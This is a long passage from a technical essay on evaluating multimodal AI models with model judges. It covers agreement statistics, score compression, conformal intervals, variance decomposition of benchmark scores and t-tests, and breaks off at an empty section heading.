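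Ordinary kappa treats a one-point disagreement the same as a four-point one, so researchers often use a weighted version for scores. The method of estimating chance agreement also matters. If people and a judge each reject 5 of 100 answers, but never the same ones, they agree on 90%. Kappa is −0.05, because the judge rejected none of the answers that people rejected, while Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.89, because the two rarely disagree. *PathOPEN* (2026), which compares two open multimodal judges with pathologists, reports exact agreement, weighted kappa and AC1 side by side, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of measure.

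### Scores against pairwise choices

The 2024 benchmark *MLLM-as-a-Judge* was an early large-scale comparison of multimodal judges with people. Six multimodal models answered questions from 14 datasets, and six of the paper's authors annotated the answers. The judges had three tasks: score one answer from 1 to 5, pick the better of two answers or declare a tie, and rank several answers.

GPT-4V was the best judge, with an average correlation of 0.490 between its scores and human scores. It made the same pairwise choice as people 63.6% of the time, or 77.3% with ties left out. On the ordering task, its average edit distance from the human order was 0.361, where 0 means the orders are identical. The paper concluded that judges resemble people in pairwise choices but differ from them in scores and longer rankings.

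A correlation and a percentage are hard to compare directly. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, a judge with correlation r puts a random pair of answers in the right order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which is 66% for r = 0.49. By this rough conversion, pairwise choices still matched people better, at 77%, but leaving out ties probably removed many of the hardest pairs and widened the difference.

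The figures also changed when Xiong, Wang and colleagues reran GPT-4V with the benchmark's code for *LLaVA-Critic* (2025). They got a correlation of 0.424 and a pairwise accuracy of 71.7% without ties.

### Three judges on 14 kinds of task

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, April 2026) tested three newer judges on 5,717 answers from the same benchmark. Each answer had one human rating from 1 to 5. All three judges are older than the strongest models of late 2026. The kappas and the last column in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

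| | LLaVA-Critic-7B | Phi-4 (15B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Always giving a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 32.2% | 34.2% | 32.1% | 31% |
| Within one point | 75.1% | 76.1% | 70.3% | 76% |
| Mean size of error | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Correlation | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 | undefined |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0 |

On the first three measures, the judges did about as well as a program that gives every answer a 4, the most common human rating. Only the correlation and kappa show that the judges' scores carry information about quality.

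Correlations of 0.30 to 0.46 are modest even for ranking, which the paper's title says judges can do. By the conversion above, they correspond to ordering 60% to 65% of random pairs correctly. Pooling all 14 task types also inflates the correlation, because the judges' scores partly reflect differences in average human rating between task types. For LLaVA-Critic-7B, the pooled correlation is 0.40, but the average of the 14 separate correlations is 0.32. The lower figure is more relevant when comparing two methods on the same kind of question.

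### From a score to an interval

Kumar and colleagues also asked how precisely a judge's output pins down the human rating. They used conformal prediction, which turns a single prediction into a range with a known success rate. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. Record the probability that the judge gives to each score from 1 to 5 at the point where it writes its score.
2. Split the answers at random into a calibration half and a test half.
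3. On the calibration half, fit a formula that predicts the human rating from the five probabilities.
4. Measure how far each prediction misses the human rating, and find the distance q that covers 90% of the misses.
5. For each test answer, predict the rating and report the interval from q below the prediction to q above it.

If the prediction is 3.2 and q is 1.5, the interval runs from 1.7 to 4.7. As long as the test answers resemble the calibration answers, about 90% of the intervals will contain the human rating, even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge's intervals will be wide. For their main results, Kumar and colleagues used a refined version in which a small neural network estimates how likely each human rating is, so the interval's width can differ between answers.

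The intervals had an average width of 3.05 points for LLaVA-Critic-7B, 3.13 for Phi-4 and 2.85 for Gemini. The maximum width on this scale is 4 points, so a typical interval excluded little. The 90% coverage is also an average over all answers, but among the answers that people rated 1, only 53% of LLaVA-Critic's intervals contained the human rating.

With LLaVA-Critic as the judge, the intervals were narrowest for questions about image aesthetics (2.08 points) and widest for infographics (3.50). They were also wider than average for mathematics (3.37) and charts (3.08). A judge assessing an answer about a chart has to find the right marks, read their values and reason about them, and an error at any step can move the score by several points. The same tasks generally had wide intervals with all three judges, although Gemini's interval for infographics was narrower, at 2.93.

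Charts had wide intervals but also LLaVA-Critic's highest correlation, 0.51. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the judge ranks these answers well but can't place them on the scale. The spread of human ratings may explain part of this. If people give many 1s and many 5s, a judge can correlate well with them by separating the extremes and still miss individual ratings by a lot. If people rate nearly everything 4, their ratings are easy to predict, so the intervals will be narrow even when the judge's scores add no information.

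### What compression does to a gain

All three judges scored poor answers too high and excellent ones too low. The table shows the average judge score for answers at each human rating.

| Human rating | LLaVA-Critic-7B | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

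Suppose a new method raises every answer's human rating from 3 to 4. Based on these averages, the judge's score would rise by 0.31 points with LLaVA-Critic or Phi-4 and by 0.62 with Gemini. An increase from 4 to 5 in the human rating would raise LLaVA-Critic's score by only 0.16. If a gain shrinks to a third of its size while the noise stays the same, detecting it takes nine times as many questions.

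Uneven compression can also create a gap between methods that people rate equally on average. If people rate all of method A's answers 3, and half of method B's answers 1 and the other half 5, both methods average 3, but LLaVA-Critic would give A 3.79 and B about 3.50.

However, the table exaggerates the compression because it sorts answers by a single human rating. Some answers got a 1 from an unusually harsh annotator, and a good judge should score those higher. Sorting by the judge's score makes the human ratings look compressed instead. The answers that Gemini scored 1 had an average human rating of 2.4, and those it scored 5 averaged 4.0. Gemini's scores were more spread out than the human ratings, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points against 1.3. Phi-4 shows clearer signs of real compression. It gave a 4 to about half of all answers, and its standard deviation was 1.1.

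### Human disagreement as a ceiling

Noise in the human ratings also limits how closely any judge's scores can correlate with them. If two annotators' ratings of the same answers have a correlation of 0.5, a judge whose scores perfectly matched the true quality of every answer would have a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with either annotator. Calculating this limit requires multiple ratings of the same answers, but Kumar and colleagues' main data has only one rating per answer.

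Kumar and colleagues therefore ran LLaVA-Critic-7B on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions, each with a rating averaged over at least three people. Exact agreement rose from 32.2% to 80.9%, the correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.91, and the average interval narrowed from 3.05 points to 0.68.

Better ratings can explain only part of this difference. Averaging three ratings can multiply a correlation by at most √3, which would raise 0.40 to about 0.70. Unless Polaris had more than five raters per caption, the rest must come from the task, because judging whether a caption fits an image is simpler than judging 14 different kinds of answers. A weak judge can still correlate poorly with clean ratings, as Phi-4 did on a sample of the same captions, with a correlation of 0.13.

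How much people agree depends on what they are rating. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), annotators marked short answers about images as correct or incorrect and agreed 98.3% of the time (0.86 after a correction for chance). People have more room to disagree about matters of taste. In *PixelBench*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had ten people with art training rank pixel art by 12 model set-ups on 100 tasks, then compared each person's rankings with the average of the other nine. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, ranged from 0.465 to 0.649. A multimodal judge scored 0.554 on the same test, higher than three of the ten people.

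### Judges trained for the job

Some models are trained as judges, often on another model's verdicts. Xiong and colleagues trained LLaVA-Critic on 113,000 examples, including about 73,000 scores from GPT-4o. The larger version, with 72 billion parameters, had an average correlation of 0.754 with GPT-4o on seven benchmarks whose prompts it had seen in training. Its correlation with people on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* was 0.393, up from 0.287 before this training but below GPT-4o's 0.439. A judge trained this way can copy its teacher's errors, so agreement with the teacher is weak evidence of agreement with people.

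The same caution applies to *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 open judges of up to 9 billion parameters on chart questions and captions, mostly against verdicts from GPT-4o and the large LLaVA-Critic. LLaVA-Critic-7B came closest, matching about 77% to 80% of the pairwise choices, but it also had the strongest bias towards long answers. Two chart or image models scored 0% because they couldn't produce the required output format.

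Two of the study's authors rated 100 answers on a five-point scale to check the two reference judges. Their ratings differed from GPT-4o's by 0.93 points on average and from the large LLaVA-Critic's by 0.81. Laskar and colleagues call this a high correlation, but average distance does not measure correlation. On Kumar and colleagues' data, a judge that gave every answer a 4 would have differed from the human ratings by 1.03 points on average.

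Judges can also be tested on answers with known errors instead of against human ratings. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-JudgeBench, a set of 3,712 pairs of answers. In most pairs, one final answer is right and the other is wrong. In the rest, both are right but one has a flaw planted in its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 64.8% of pairs and GPT-5 with reasoning in 56.6%, where guessing would give 50%. When the correct answer had no reasoning and the wrong one had a full explanation, Gemini chose correctly only 23.3% of the time.

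Judges were also less accurate when both answers came from the same model. With short reasoning, Gemini's accuracy was 87.2% for answers from different models and 73.6% for answers from the same model. Many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself, which resembles the harder case.

Three existing 7B judges scored between 44.5% and 48.0%, below the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B at 50.8%. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs that varied both correctness and length raised its score to 62.4%, so specialized training can help if it targets the errors that matter.

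### Measurements with newer judges

Several studies from 2026 tested recent models as judges, though mostly on tasks other than answering questions about images. In *KnowVis* (2026), judges answered checklist questions about generated images. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 94.5% of the questions in the original run and 91.7% in a rerun with the same settings. Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed on 92.2% and GPT-5.5 on 91.3%, so rerunning the same judge changed agreement about as much as switching to another model.

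Judges agreed with humans much less when they had to assess visual quality without a detailed checklist or compare fine differences. In *VisionQ* (2026), judges picked the best output among several computer vision methods. The strongest judge agreed with experts 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% by chance. On questions where two human raters and the original paper's authors all agreed, it was wrong one time in five.

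*EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores with human ratings on 48 work products made by AI agents. The correlation was 0.79 for the 24 text items but −0.26 for the 24 visual ones. With so few items, the visual result is compatible with no correlation or a weak positive one, but not with one near 0.79. On a larger set of visual items, Sonnet's and GPT-5.4's scores correlated at 0.87, so two judges can agree closely even when at least one of them disagrees with people.

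The closest evidence on free-text answers about images comes from *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), where a judge agreed with experts on more than 87% of 100 open-ended questions about hazards in warehouses and similar sites. Agreement on one benchmark doesn't carry over to others. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of language-model judges that isn't specific to images, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on one benchmark and 0.88 on two others. GPT-4o ranked 8th of 21 judges on the first benchmark and 18th on the other two.

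### High agreement and small differences

Suppose a judge marks answers right or wrong and agrees with human raters on 95% of them. If it wrongly accepts 2.5% of method A's answers and wrongly rejects another 2.5%, the errors cancel and A's total is correct. If it wrongly accepts 3.5% of method B's answers and wrongly rejects 1.5%, agreement is still 95%, but B's total is 2 percentage points too high.

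Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share a of a method's answers and wrongly rejects a share r. Its agreement with people is then 1 − (a + r), while the error in the method's total is a − r. At 95% agreement, each method's total could be off by as much as 5 points in either direction, so the gap between two methods could be off by as much as 10. To guarantee the direction of a one-point gain from agreement alone, the judge would have to agree with people on more than 99.5% of each method's answers.

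Errors of this kind do differ between models. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on 120 answers about scientific figures. GPT-4o scored all four models lower than people did, by 9.4 points for Gemma 3 27B and 25.6 points for GPT-5.2, which distorts the gap between those two by about 16 points. The rank correlation with the human scores was still 0.80, which for four models means that GPT-4o swapped one neighbouring pair in the ranking.

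Correlations between rankings of models are especially insensitive to errors in close comparisons, because large differences between strong and weak models dominate them. In *PixelBench*, the judge's ranking of the 12 set-ups had a correlation of 0.958 with the human ranking. A judge that swapped first with second, third with fourth and so on would get the same value, despite reversing all six of those close comparisons. That didn't happen here, since people and the judge both ranked GPT-6 Astra first, but the correlation alone couldn't show that.

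Checking a claimed gain therefore requires human ratings of both methods' answers, with wrong acceptances and wrong rejections counted separately for each method. Even a judge that makes few errors can change a total score by a percentage point or two. In *SkillForgeBench*, GPT-5.5 rarely disagreed with the human grader. On one strict completion score, the human grader and the first GPT-5.5 run both gave 28%, while the second run gave 30%, a difference of one task out of 50.

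## The separate sources of variation in a benchmark score

A benchmark score would be uncertain even if the judge scored every answer perfectly. The model might answer the same questions differently on another run, and it might score higher or lower on another set of equally good questions. Judge noise, answer noise and question noise all contribute to the total uncertainty, and each shrinks at a different rate as the evaluation grows.

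### Adding up the variances

Suppose a benchmark has N questions, a model answers each question K times, and the judge scores each answer R times. The benchmark score is the average of all these scores. Its variance follows from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a quantity X by sorting its values into groups Z:

Var(X) = Var(E[X | Z]) + E[Var(X | Z)].

E stands for a long-run average. The total variance is the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups.

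For a single question, the groups are the possible answers. Let σ_a² be the variance across answers of the judge's mean score, and σ_j² the variance of repeated judge scores for the same answer. Averaging R judge runs per answer reduces the judge variance to σ_j²/R, so one answer's average score has variance σ_a² + σ_j²/R. Averaging over K independent answers divides this sum by K.

Across the benchmark, the groups are the questions. Let σ_q² be the variance between questions in the model's long-run average score. The law adds this to the variance within questions, and averaging over N independent questions divides everything by N:

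Var(mean score) = σ_q²/N + σ_a²/(NK) + σ_j²/(NKR).

Extra judge runs shrink only the last term. Extra answers shrink the last two, and extra questions shrink all three.

### Comparing two methods on the same questions

The question variance is often large because some questions are much harder than others. But when methods A and B answer the same questions, they face the same hard ones, and much of this variance cancels. If A(x) and B(x) are their long-run average scores on question x, then

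Var[A(x) − B(x)] = Var[A(x)] + Var[B(x)] − 2 Cov[A(x), B(x)].

The covariance, Cov, measures how closely the two scores rise and fall together. Suppose each method's average scores have a standard deviation of 0.35 across questions. If the methods answered different questions, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores would be 0.49. If they answered the same questions and their scores had a correlation of 0.84, it would be 0.20.

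With σ_d² for the variance of the per-question difference, and equal noise for both methods, the variance of the gain is

Var(gain) = σ_d²/N + 2σ_a²/(NK) + 2σ_j²/(NKR).

Pairing doesn't cancel answer noise or judge noise, because each method has its own answers and the judge scores them separately. Both terms therefore have a factor of 2.

Suppose a benchmark the size of MM-Vet has 218 questions, each scored from 0 to 1, and the standard deviations are 0.20 for the true difference per question, 0.25 for each method's answers and 0.05 for the judge's scores of each method. With one answer per question and one judge run, the standard error of the gain is √[(0.04 + 0.125 + 0.005)/218] = 0.0279, or 2.79 points on a 100-point scale.

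| Answers per question | Judge runs per answer | Judge calls per method | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 218 | 2.79 points |
| 1 | 5 | 1,090 | 2.76 points |
| 5 | 1 | 1,090 | 1.74 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 1.35 points |

Scoring the same answers five times hardly helps, because judge noise makes up only 3% of the variance. Using the same number of judge calls to score fresh answers cuts the standard error by more than a third. This doesn't depend on the judge being unusually consistent. MM-Vet reported a ± of 0.6 for LLaVA-7B with GPT-4 as the judge in 2023, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 per answer. With that value, the first row would rise only to 2.88.

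The 1.5-point gap between methods scoring 30.0 and 31.5 is about half the standard error in the first row. Someone who reran only the judge would see the gap vary with a standard deviation of 0.48 points and might conclude that the gain was three times the noise.

### Variation that more questions do not reduce

Some sources of variation shift a method's whole score. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. Retraining with another seed may produce a model that is slightly better or worse across the benchmark. A judge may also give one method extra credit throughout, which is called an interaction between judge and method.

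Let σ_t² be the variance of the training shifts and σ_c² that of the interaction. With T trained copies of each method and J judge models,

Var(gain) = σ_d²/N + 2σ_a²/(NK) + 2σ_j²/(NKR) + 2σ_t²/T + 2σ_c²/J,

where K counts a method's answers to a question across all its copies, and R counts the runs across all judges. The last two terms do not contain N. If training shifts have a standard deviation of 1 point and the interaction one of 0.5 points, a comparison with one copy per method and one judge can't have a standard error below √(2 + 0.5), or 1.58 points, even with a million questions.

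Whether to include these two terms depends on the claim. A developer who says one particular model beats another under a named judge can leave both out. Researchers who say their training method is better need the training term, because readers will train their own models.

*Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks* (Nikitha SR, 2025) measured how much scores on 14 benchmarks change between training runs. Nikitha SR trained LLaVA-1.5 five times with different seeds and five times with the same seed, and repeated this for the last training stage of InternVL2.5, another open multimodal model. The results for MM-Vet, which uses a GPT model as the judge, were as follows:

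| Model | Mean score, different seeds | Standard deviation, different seeds | Standard deviation, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.7 | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 32.4 | 0.63 | 1.65 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 31.7 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 40.6 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 39.9 | 3.09 | 1.06 |

Fixing the seed did not make training repeatable. The paper calls its figures variances but defines them as standard deviations. They include variation from answering and judging as well as training, because each trained copy wrote its own answers and the judge scored each set separately. The variation from training alone must therefore be smaller than the table's figures.

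Five runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For two of the models, the spread was larger with a fixed seed than with varying seeds, although fixing the seed should remove a source of variation. Even the difference between standard deviations of 3.09 and 1.06 for the largest model falls just short of statistical significance.

Scores varied most on small benchmarks. With different seeds, LLaVA's standard deviation was 4.22 points on a 76-question test but 0.04 on VQAv2, which is very large. SR points out that papers often credit gains of 0.5 to 1 point to a change in a model's design. Retraining the same design can change the MM-Vet score by that much.

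### How much a model's answers vary

Answer noise can be large even without retraining. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested multimodal models on multiple-choice questions about visual illusions. One category, with about 117 questions, includes pictures in which the model has to find the odd one out in a repeating pattern. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, answered the whole set five times.

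| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3's score in the category | 30.8% | 35.0% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 37.6% |

The number of questions o3 answered correctly ranged from 36 to 47 across runs, and the standard deviation of its score was 4.0 points. Judge noise can't explain this variation, because the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same score as a fixed matching rule in every run. The standard deviation would have been about 4.5 points if o3 had a 37% chance of success on every question, so its success on many of these questions seems to have been largely a matter of luck.

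Random variation in an average score shrinks as the number of questions grows. o3's average judge score over all six categories stayed between 59.2% and 61.0%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a series of Arabic language models, shows the same effect in text-only tests. Almost 90% of results varied by less than one point over three runs, but on a benchmark with 100 questions the average standard deviation was 3.1 points.

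Newer models' scores still vary between runs. *VISTA* (2026) reports that its visual reasoning system scored 61.5%, 61.5% and 66.7% in three runs of one visual benchmark. *BOP-Refer* (2026) tested how well models from late 2026 locate objects in images, using a geometric measure instead of a judge. Over three runs, the standard deviation on the main 3D measure was at most 1.2 points. That is small next to Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of 13.8 points, but too large to separate Claude Opus 5.5 from Gemini 4 Argon, which were at most a point apart.

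Answer noise is not always much larger than judge noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measured both for multimodal agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Repeating the whole task three times gave standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Rerunning only the judge on finished work gave 0.95 and 0.79, respectively. The full repetition should vary at least as much as the judge alone, but for Kimi it varied less, which again shows how little three runs can establish.

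In a text-only example, *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times, and its quality index had a standard deviation of 0.94 points. Formal checks of task completion accounted for 60.5% of the variance. On half of the 32 test cases, the agent passed these checks in some runs but not others, so most of the variation came from the agent's work, not the judge's scores.

### Answer noise against question noise

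Whether fresh answers are worth collecting depends on how answer noise compares with question noise. Wang (2025) measured both across many benchmarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. He calls the variation from generating different answers to a given question "prediction noise", and the variation from drawing a finite sample of questions "data noise". Their variances add up to the variance of the "total noise".

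Separate error bars for two models don't show how much of the noise cancels when the models are compared. Wang therefore uses an all-pairs method. For every pair of models on a benchmark, he computes the score difference on each question and estimates the noise in the average difference. Where a benchmark has several answers per question, he also splits this noise into its two parts. Repeating this for more than a hundred thousand pairs shows which patterns hold generally. He leaves out pairs whose scores are so far apart that their order isn't in doubt.

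In these paired comparisons, answer noise usually exceeded question noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from answers. Models with similar overall scores tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so pairing removes most of the question noise, but each model's answers still vary independently.

The effect was stronger for two closely related models, trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 software problems. The standard error from questions was about a sixth of that from answers. The gain was 1.7 times its standard error with one answer per problem, and 3.5 times after averaging over five successive stages of training.

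HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. When two models score near 50% on it, the smallest difference a comparison can detect is about 11 points if it uses one answer per problem and doesn't pair the models' results by problem. Either pairing the results or averaging over many answers per problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Wang also found that the total noise was predictable. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two similar models was usually close to

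√[p(1 − p)/N],

where p is the share of questions the models get right. For two models at 30% on 218 questions, this gives 3.1 points, slightly above the 2.79 in the running example.

All of his data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong. Partial-credit scores may vary less from answer to answer, and they also include judge noise, so his ratios may not apply to free-text answers about images. The LLaVA-Bench results are consistent with his, since the relative score varied far more when LLaVA wrote new answers than when GPT-4 rescored old ones.

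Lowering a model's temperature reduces answer noise, but it doesn't make the comparison more certain. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise was larger than question noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time at a normal temperature may always solve it or always fail at a low temperature, so variation that was answer noise is now counted as question noise.

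The formula implies that a small standard deviation across repeated runs can't show whether two models differ. The runs all use the same questions, so their spread leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a multimodal benchmark, reached this conclusion after finding standard deviations below 0.5 points for a model at temperature 0. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about images, found standard deviations below 0.6 points over three runs but took this as a sign that the differences between models were real.

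With five answers per method, some answer noise and judge noise remains in the per-question difference, so its variance in the running example is 0.066 instead of the true 0.04. Researchers correct for this by estimating the noise from the spread within each question and subtracting its share. Without this correction, Wang's estimates of question noise from five answers were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

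He also shows that the standard deviation of a few benchmark totals is a poor measure of answer noise. Calculating the variance within each question, averaging over the questions and dividing by N gives a better estimate. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimates from the totals had about 500 times the variance of those from individual questions. The per-question method doesn't work for training runs, because a new seed changes the answers to all questions together.

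### Decompositions that include the judge

The choice of judge model can outweigh all the other sources of variation in an estimate of a single model's score. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) derive nearly the same formula as above, with an added term for the choice of judge. They had five models answer the 80 text-only questions of MT-Bench ten times, and the same five models scored all the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the variance for a single score.

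| Source of variance | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1.53 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Answers | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Choice of judge | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Remainder | 1.49 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The remainder combines judge noise with the judges' disagreements about particular questions and answers. With 80 questions, the variance from questions, answers and the remainder shrinks to almost nothing, but the variance from the choice of judge stays the same. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, the choice of judge contributes a standard deviation of 0.65 points, and the other sources together contribute 0.12.

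Much of this is general leniency, which cancels when two models are compared, but the rest can change the gap between them. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.11 points when scores were averaged over all five judges, and by 0.76 points when GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

Answer noise is much smaller than question noise in this table. This may not contradict Wang, because the table describes single scores, and pairing would remove much of the question variance. A right-or-wrong test also turns many small differences between answers into a full point or nothing, whereas a ten-point scale can record them as small differences. The answer variances of zero mean only that answer noise was too small to detect beside the remainder.

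*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds prompt wording to the sources of variation. In a text-only safety test, three judges rated 141 responses from four models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and differences between judges over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between items in the same category contributed 20.8%, and repeated calls to the same judge less than 0.5%.

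Collecting more data with the same judge can make a confidence interval more misleading. Messing simulated this with text-only comparisons from Chatbot Arena. He computed ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt, and checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five prompts. With 100 comparisons, coverage was reasonable. With 2,000, it fell to 78%, because the intervals had narrowed around the result for that judge and prompt. His model leaves out the interaction between judge and method, so his percentages describe uncertainty about a score, not about a gain.

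Other decompositions have no separate term for the judge, but they show that question wording also affects scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered text questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typing errors and extra spaces. These changes accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most open models, and for over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The study used one answer per version of each question, so these shares include answer noise.

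Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) separated variation between repeated answers from variation between prompts in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. Twelve models each answered ten versions of a prompt asking for uses of a plastic bottle, 100 times per version. Variation between repeated answers made up 10.6% of the variance in originality but 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas. The share of variance due to answer noise therefore depends on which quality the benchmark measures, even for the same set of answers.

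### How to spend a fixed budget of judge calls

Suppose a team can afford C judge calls for each method, so that NKR = C. The variance of the gain, apart from training and the choice of judge, is then

(KRσ_d² + 2Rσ_a² + 2σ_j²) / C.

This is smallest when K and R are both 1, so the best use of a call is a new question, answered once and judged once. When the questions run out, the next best use is a new answer to an old question, followed by scoring an old answer again.

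In the running example, doubling the number of calls from 218 to 436 lowers the standard error from 2.79 points to 1.97 with new questions, 2.19 with a second answer to each question, and 2.77 with a second judge run.

The order can change when costs differ. Writing a good question about an image, with a reference answer, may cost much more than having a model answer it. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of a programming benchmark without a judge, gives a formula for the best number of answers per question:

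K = √[(variance within questions / variance between questions) × (cost of a new question / cost of another answer)].

For the gain in the running example, the variance is 0.13 within questions and 0.04 between them. If a new question costs ten times as much as another pair of judged answers, the best number of pairs per question is between five and six.

With the example's values, a second judge run is more worthwhile than fresh answers only when producing an answer costs more than 50 times as much as judging it. That might be the case for an agent that works for hours, but it is unlikely for a short answer about an image. The threshold would be lower with a noisier judge or a model whose answers vary less.

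A benchmark can use several judges without making more calls. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges, so that each new answer goes to the next one. Every judge then scores the same number of answers, and their differences in leniency cancel out in the average. Having five judges score the same answer uses five calls but samples only one answer.

With five calls per question on MT-Bench, a single judge picked a different top model from the full panel in 51% of simulated evaluations. The rate was 27% with all five judges on one answer and 20% with rotation. At 50 calls per question, the top model under rotation differed from the panel's in only 0.2% of cases, compared with about half for a single judge. These figures measure agreement with the panel's average, not with human ratings.

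Messing's projections also show more benefit from adding judges than from repeating calls. For the safety test, using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and repeating every call eight times would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Repeated calls are more useful when the goal is an accurate score for each answer, for example to choose training data. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) describes a method that learns during scoring which answers get the most variable scores and makes more calls for those. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the idea to judges with different prices and noise levels.

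## What a t-test across repeated runs shows

Scoring the same answers again does little to reduce the uncertainty in a gain, but it is easy, so a researcher might do it a few times and compare two methods' total scores with a t-test. The test compares the gap between the totals with the variation between trials. Anything that stays the same in every trial does not contribute to that variation, so the meaning of the result depends on what the researcher samples again for each trial.

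### The null hypothesis and the p-value

Suppose a judge scores fixed answers from methods A and B several times. The usual null hypothesis in a significance test is that, over very many runs, the judge would give both sets of answers the same average total. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.03 means that chance alone would produce such a gap in 3% of repetitions. It doesn't mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, because that probability also depends on how plausible a difference was beforehand.

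Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a text-only study, notes that this 5% threshold is a convention with no deeper meaning. A sound test at this threshold gives a false positive, meaning it rejects a true null hypothesis, 5% of the time. That limit applies only to the null hypothesis being tested. A test can have a 5% false positive rate for "the judge scores these two sets of answers equally" and a far higher rate for "these two methods are equally good".

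A two-sided test counts gaps in either direction, while a one-sided test counts only gaps in favour of one method. When that method leads, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one, so researchers should choose the direction before they see the scores. The p-values below are two-sided unless marked one-sided.

### Student's, Welch's and the paired test

The t statistic is the gap divided by its estimated standard error. Let m_A and m_B be the methods' mean totals, s_A and s_B the standard deviations of their totals across trials, and n_A and n_B the numbers of trials.

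Student's t-test assumes that both methods' totals vary equally from trial to trial, and it combines the two standard deviations into one estimate s:

t = (m_B − m_A) / [s √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)], with s² = [(n_A − 1)s_A² + (n_B − 1)s_B²] / (n_A + n_B − 2).

Welch's t-test allows the methods to have different spreads:

t = (m_B − m_A) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

The paired t-test first matches each trial of A with a trial of B and takes the difference d in each of the n pairs. With the mean difference m_d and the standard deviation of the differences s_d,

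t = m_d / (s_d/√n).

With few trials, the estimated standard error may be too small by luck. The t distribution allows for this through its degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the trials give about the spread. Student's test has n_A + n_B − 2 degrees of freedom and the paired test has n − 1. Welch's test has

(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [(s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1)].

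For a p-value below 0.05, t must exceed 4.30 with 2 degrees of freedom, 2.78 with 4, 2.31 with 8 and 1.96 with infinitely many.

All three tests assume that the trials (or pairs of trials) are independent and that the totals (or their differences) roughly follow a normal distribution. A total over many questions is often close to normal, but the trials may not be independent. For example, if the judge's provider returned stored replies, the trials would show less noise than the judge actually has, and t would be too large.

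### Three judge runs on LLaVA-Bench

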